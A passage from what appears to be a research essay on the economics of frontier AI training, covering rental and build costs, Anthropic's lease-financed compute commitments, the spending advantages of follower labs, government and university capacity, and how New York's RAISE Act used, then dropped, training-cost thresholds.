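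The two forecasts describe different totals, but one can be converted into the other. With the yearly factors used for the example cluster, a $200 billion system in a $90 billion site costs about $64 billion a year including electricity, or $16 billion for a 90-day run. Cottier and colleagues' trend reaches $23 billion in June 2030. The two figures agree fairly well, given that the interval for the trend's growth rate implies a range of $6 billion to $90 billion by then.

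### Renting instead of building

A developer that rents chips needs far less money upfront than one that builds a cluster. At the September 2026 rate of $2.75 per chip-hour, the example run costs $594 million, while building the cluster and its site costs $6.9 billion, almost 12 times as much. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI.

However, companies rarely rent computing on this scale by the month. Cloud companies build new sites for these customers and want long commitments in return. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases and owes much of it regardless of how much its customers use. Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX's AI business and Microsoft account for at least $389.9 billion of that. Chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts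 the total at roughly $800 billion.

Anthropic's commitments equal about 12 years of its spending at the third-quarter rate, so it has in effect committed to keep growing. By June 2026 its customers had contracted for far less, about $10.8 billion of future revenue, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has started to offer lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

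Leases spread the financing over more companies. Anthropic leases TPU racks from a company that borrowed $34.5 billion to buy them. Epoch AI describes a similar arrangement for the buildings, in which five project companies have issued about $15.2 billion of debt to build 1.43 GW of IT capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will lease this capacity and supply it to Anthropic.

Broadcom's promise to the lenders financing the racks is limited to a reported $29 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Google similarly supports the rent on the buildings.

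None of this makes the computing cheaper for the tenant. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at the interest rates on that debt takes about $8 billion a year. When Anthropic announced its building program in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. It could afford the plan only if revenue grew several times over, and by May 2026 annualized revenue had passed $47 billion.

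Epoch AI concludes that labs can raise money well beyond their current profits, at least while suppliers are willing to take on part of the risk. That condition limits which labs can do so. Broadcom and Google profit from every TPU system deployed, and they chose to back a customer whose revenue was growing very quickly. A new developer without such a backer would pay more to borrow, if it could borrow at all.

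Large companies now use the same methods. Van Nieuwerburgh describes hyperscalers combining direct ownership with leases, joint ventures and separate financing companies, as Meta did with Blue Owl at Hyperion. He writes that these arrangements "transform rather than eliminate risk". They can put more debt on a building than the hyperscaler's own accounts show, and the lenders all depend on a few tenants and on continued demand for AI. An analyst who judges what a developer can afford from its cash and reported debt will miss these obligations, just as component-price estimates omit interest.

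### What a follower has to spend

Full development cost can overstate the barrier for companies behind the frontier. Leaders spend part of their experiment budget finding out which ideas work, and followers can skip some of that search by reading publications, studying a released model's behavior, or training on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Knowing that something is possible also helps developers decide where to look.

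A follower that already knew the results of all the research would need to pay only for the final training run. Applying OpenAI's ratio of research computing to final runs would overstate such a company's costs tenfold. If training costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, a forecaster using that ratio would expect the company to drop out 2.6 years too early.

No real company can get all its research results from others, and the evidence on how much followers save is weak. If followers skip experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their research computing. Denain and Wu find a larger share at MiniMax, but not clearly at Z.ai. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models, which would fit with MiniMax skipping experiments. But MiniMax's share falls to about Z.ai's level when its video models are excluded, and Denain and Wu call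 the evidence inconclusive.

The size of the budgets is more informative than the shares. OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost about 23 times as much as one year of Z.ai's. If a model's quality depended only on research spending, and spending at the frontier grew 2.4-fold each year, Z.ai would be about 3.6 years behind.

The gap is much smaller in cybersecurity, the one area with a recent measurement. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cybersecurity skills, matched the scores the closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The comparison is rough because it covers a single skill and Z.ai has probably raised its spending since the year its accounts cover. Still, those two limitations would have to explain about three years of difference to eliminate the follower's discount, and they probably can't.

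Followers have low costs because other companies have already paid for the expensive experiments. Those low costs apply to models half a year or more behind the best, and a company that wants to lead must pay for its own experiments. Leaders can also make following more expensive by publishing less and limiting access to their models.

### Budgets in 2026

The five largest hyperscalers spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh gives a projection of more than $800 billion for 2026. The $290 billion site forecast for 2030 equals about 36 percent of that 2026 projection. Spread over two years of construction, the site would take most of the average company's projected 2026 spending each year. Even if the forecast is too low by half, the richest of the five could probably pay for it.

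Hyperscalers also have computing that they could redirect to frontier training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing probably goes to other uses. A company like Google can move some of its chips from cloud customers or advertising to training, though it would lose the revenue they earn there. Errors in component-price estimates therefore mostly affect how much hyperscalers must borrow and when, because their spending has caught up with their operating cash flow.

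Independent developers match them in computing, though they rent nearly all of it. These are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, with every chip converted to the equivalent number of H100s:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
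| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI business | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The example cluster of 100,000 H100s would have been about 6 percent of OpenAI's capacity. A billion-dollar training run would be only 2 percent of the company's $50 billion computing budget for 2026.

The strain on independent developers comes from their whole budget. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026, so the company was on course to spend more on computing than it earned. Anthropic was better placed. Mowshowitz reports that it had $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter, spent nearly $10 billion on computing, and had $131 billion on hand.

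For AI developers that depend on investors, a cost error could decide whether a plan works. OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic's Finances Ahead of Their IPOs* reports that OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on computing for research in 2028 and to burn $85 billion that year. That research spending was $5 billion in 2024, so it would have to grow 2.2 times a year. If the same research cost 20 percent more than planned, OpenAI would need another $24 billion from investors that year. A hyperscaler could cover the same overrun with income from its other businesses.

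Governments have spent far less than companies on any one system. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the most expensive American government systems, Frontier and El Capitan, at about $600 million each, and the government probably paid well below what companies pay. El Capitan, the largest known public system in March 2025, had the computing performance of about 44,000 H100s, or 22 percent of that of Colossus.

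With every chip working at 25 to 35 percent of peak speed, a system of that size would need 76 to 106 days for a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the laws discussed below begin to apply. El Capitan was built for other scientific work, though, and spending three months on one model would displace that work.

The gap between public and private systems is also growing. The performance of leading public systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year from 2019 to early 2025, compared with 2.7 for company systems. If both rates have held since then, the largest public system now has about 12 percent of the performance of the largest private one. France, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have all invested in AI infrastructure, but most of these projects were small compared with the leading American sites.

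A government can also rent computing capacity. The $600 million that the Frontier supercomputer cost would pay for the example run at September's price. Cost estimates therefore matter less to a government that wants one capable model than to one that wants to stay at the frontier and would have to match a leading developer's spending every year.

Universities' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65 percent in 2012 to 10 percent in 2023, according to research that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites. The paper adds that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academic researchers.

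Using 2,000 H100s for 90 days costs about $12 million at $2.75 per GPU-hour. On the trend estimated by Cottier and colleagues, the cost of the most expensive training run passed that figure in late 2021. If real costs were twice their estimates, it passed that figure around the start of 2021. No plausible correction to the estimates would let universities train frontier models again.

A university with $12 million could in principle repeat a final training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, if it already had the recipe, the data and the engineers. That run's reported 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $7.7 million at the same price. The larger loss is in independent scrutiny, because academic researchers have traditionally tested and criticized new systems, and they cannot do that as well with models much smaller than the ones companies sell.

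### Laws that count training cost

Some lawmakers have used training cost to decide which models a law should cover, so how that cost is counted is a legal question. California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and replaced with an amended version on March 27, 2026.

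| Text | Computing | Money | Price to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | Average cloud prices at the start of training |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | Published cloud prices |
| RAISE Act, distilled models | No separate minimum | Training cost above $5 million | Published cloud prices |
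| RAISE Act, March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning | Developer's yearly revenue above $500 million | None needed |

*New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts New York's RAISE Act with SB 1047, which critics called too broad, and lists the cost threshold among the features that make the RAISE Act narrower. But SB 1047's final text set the same compute and cost thresholds for newly trained models, so the cost threshold is not what distinguishes the two bills.

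Both texts priced computing at market rates and let the developer make the assessment, provided it was reasonable. The online commentary *RTFB* calls New York's definition as clear and generous as one could hope. A practical advantage of the definition is that the same run gets the same figure whether a company owns its chips or rents them. If the law had counted an owner's actual cost, the example run would have been valued at $265 million for a hyperscaler and $594 million for a tenant.

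Changes in market prices, however, can determine whether the law covers a model, even if the model and its risks stay the same. A distilled model that needed 2.5 million H100-hours would have cost $4.3 million at October 2025's price of $1.70 an hour, below the $5 million threshold in the version of the law published by the New York State Senate. At September 2026's price of $2.75, it would have cost $6.9 million, and the law would have covered it.

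The $100 million line was less sensitive to the rent, because the computing threshold mostly determined which runs were covered. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million H100-hours at 25 percent of peak speed, which costs $191 million at the lower rent and $309 million at the higher one. The rent would have to fall below 90 cents an hour for such a run to be exempt on cost.

At the rate of chip improvement that Cottier and colleagues use, the price of 10^26 operations would fall from $225 million, at $2 an hour, to $100 million in about two and a half years. The cost test may then exempt new models that the computing test still covers. That would make sense if lawmakers care about the scale of investment, but not if they care about what the models can do.

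The date when a training-cost trend crosses a legal threshold also depends on which prices are used. Cottier and colleagues' amortized trend passes $100 million in April 2024. At rental prices, which are twice as high and which the laws would have used, it passes in about June 2023. A legislator who set a threshold from a published amortized estimate would therefore have covered less expensive training runs than intended.

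New York's cost test also applied to developers. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) says the bill defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent a total of more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Read literally, the definition covers only the computing that trained those models, so a company could spend ten times as much on experiments without any of it counting toward the $100 million.

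The amendment removed the problem by dropping cost. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced a computing-based definition with a revenue-based one, so fewer developers have additional obligations. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the result closely tracks California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

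The new text, also published by the New York State Senate, still counts operations. The 10^26 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, while cost estimates often leave unclear whether they cover that later work. Including it could make a large difference for a model like Beam, whose reinforcement learning used more than twice the GPU-hours of its main training phase, although chips do fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning.

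Revenue is easier to check than training cost, because auditors examine it and nobody has to choose a price per chip-hour. The threshold also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small lab inside a large group cannot stay below it. OpenAI's revenue is about eighty times the $500 million threshold. The revenue test misses a developer that trains very large models with investors' money before it has much revenue. Under the cost test, that developer would have counted as large once its training bill passed $100 million.
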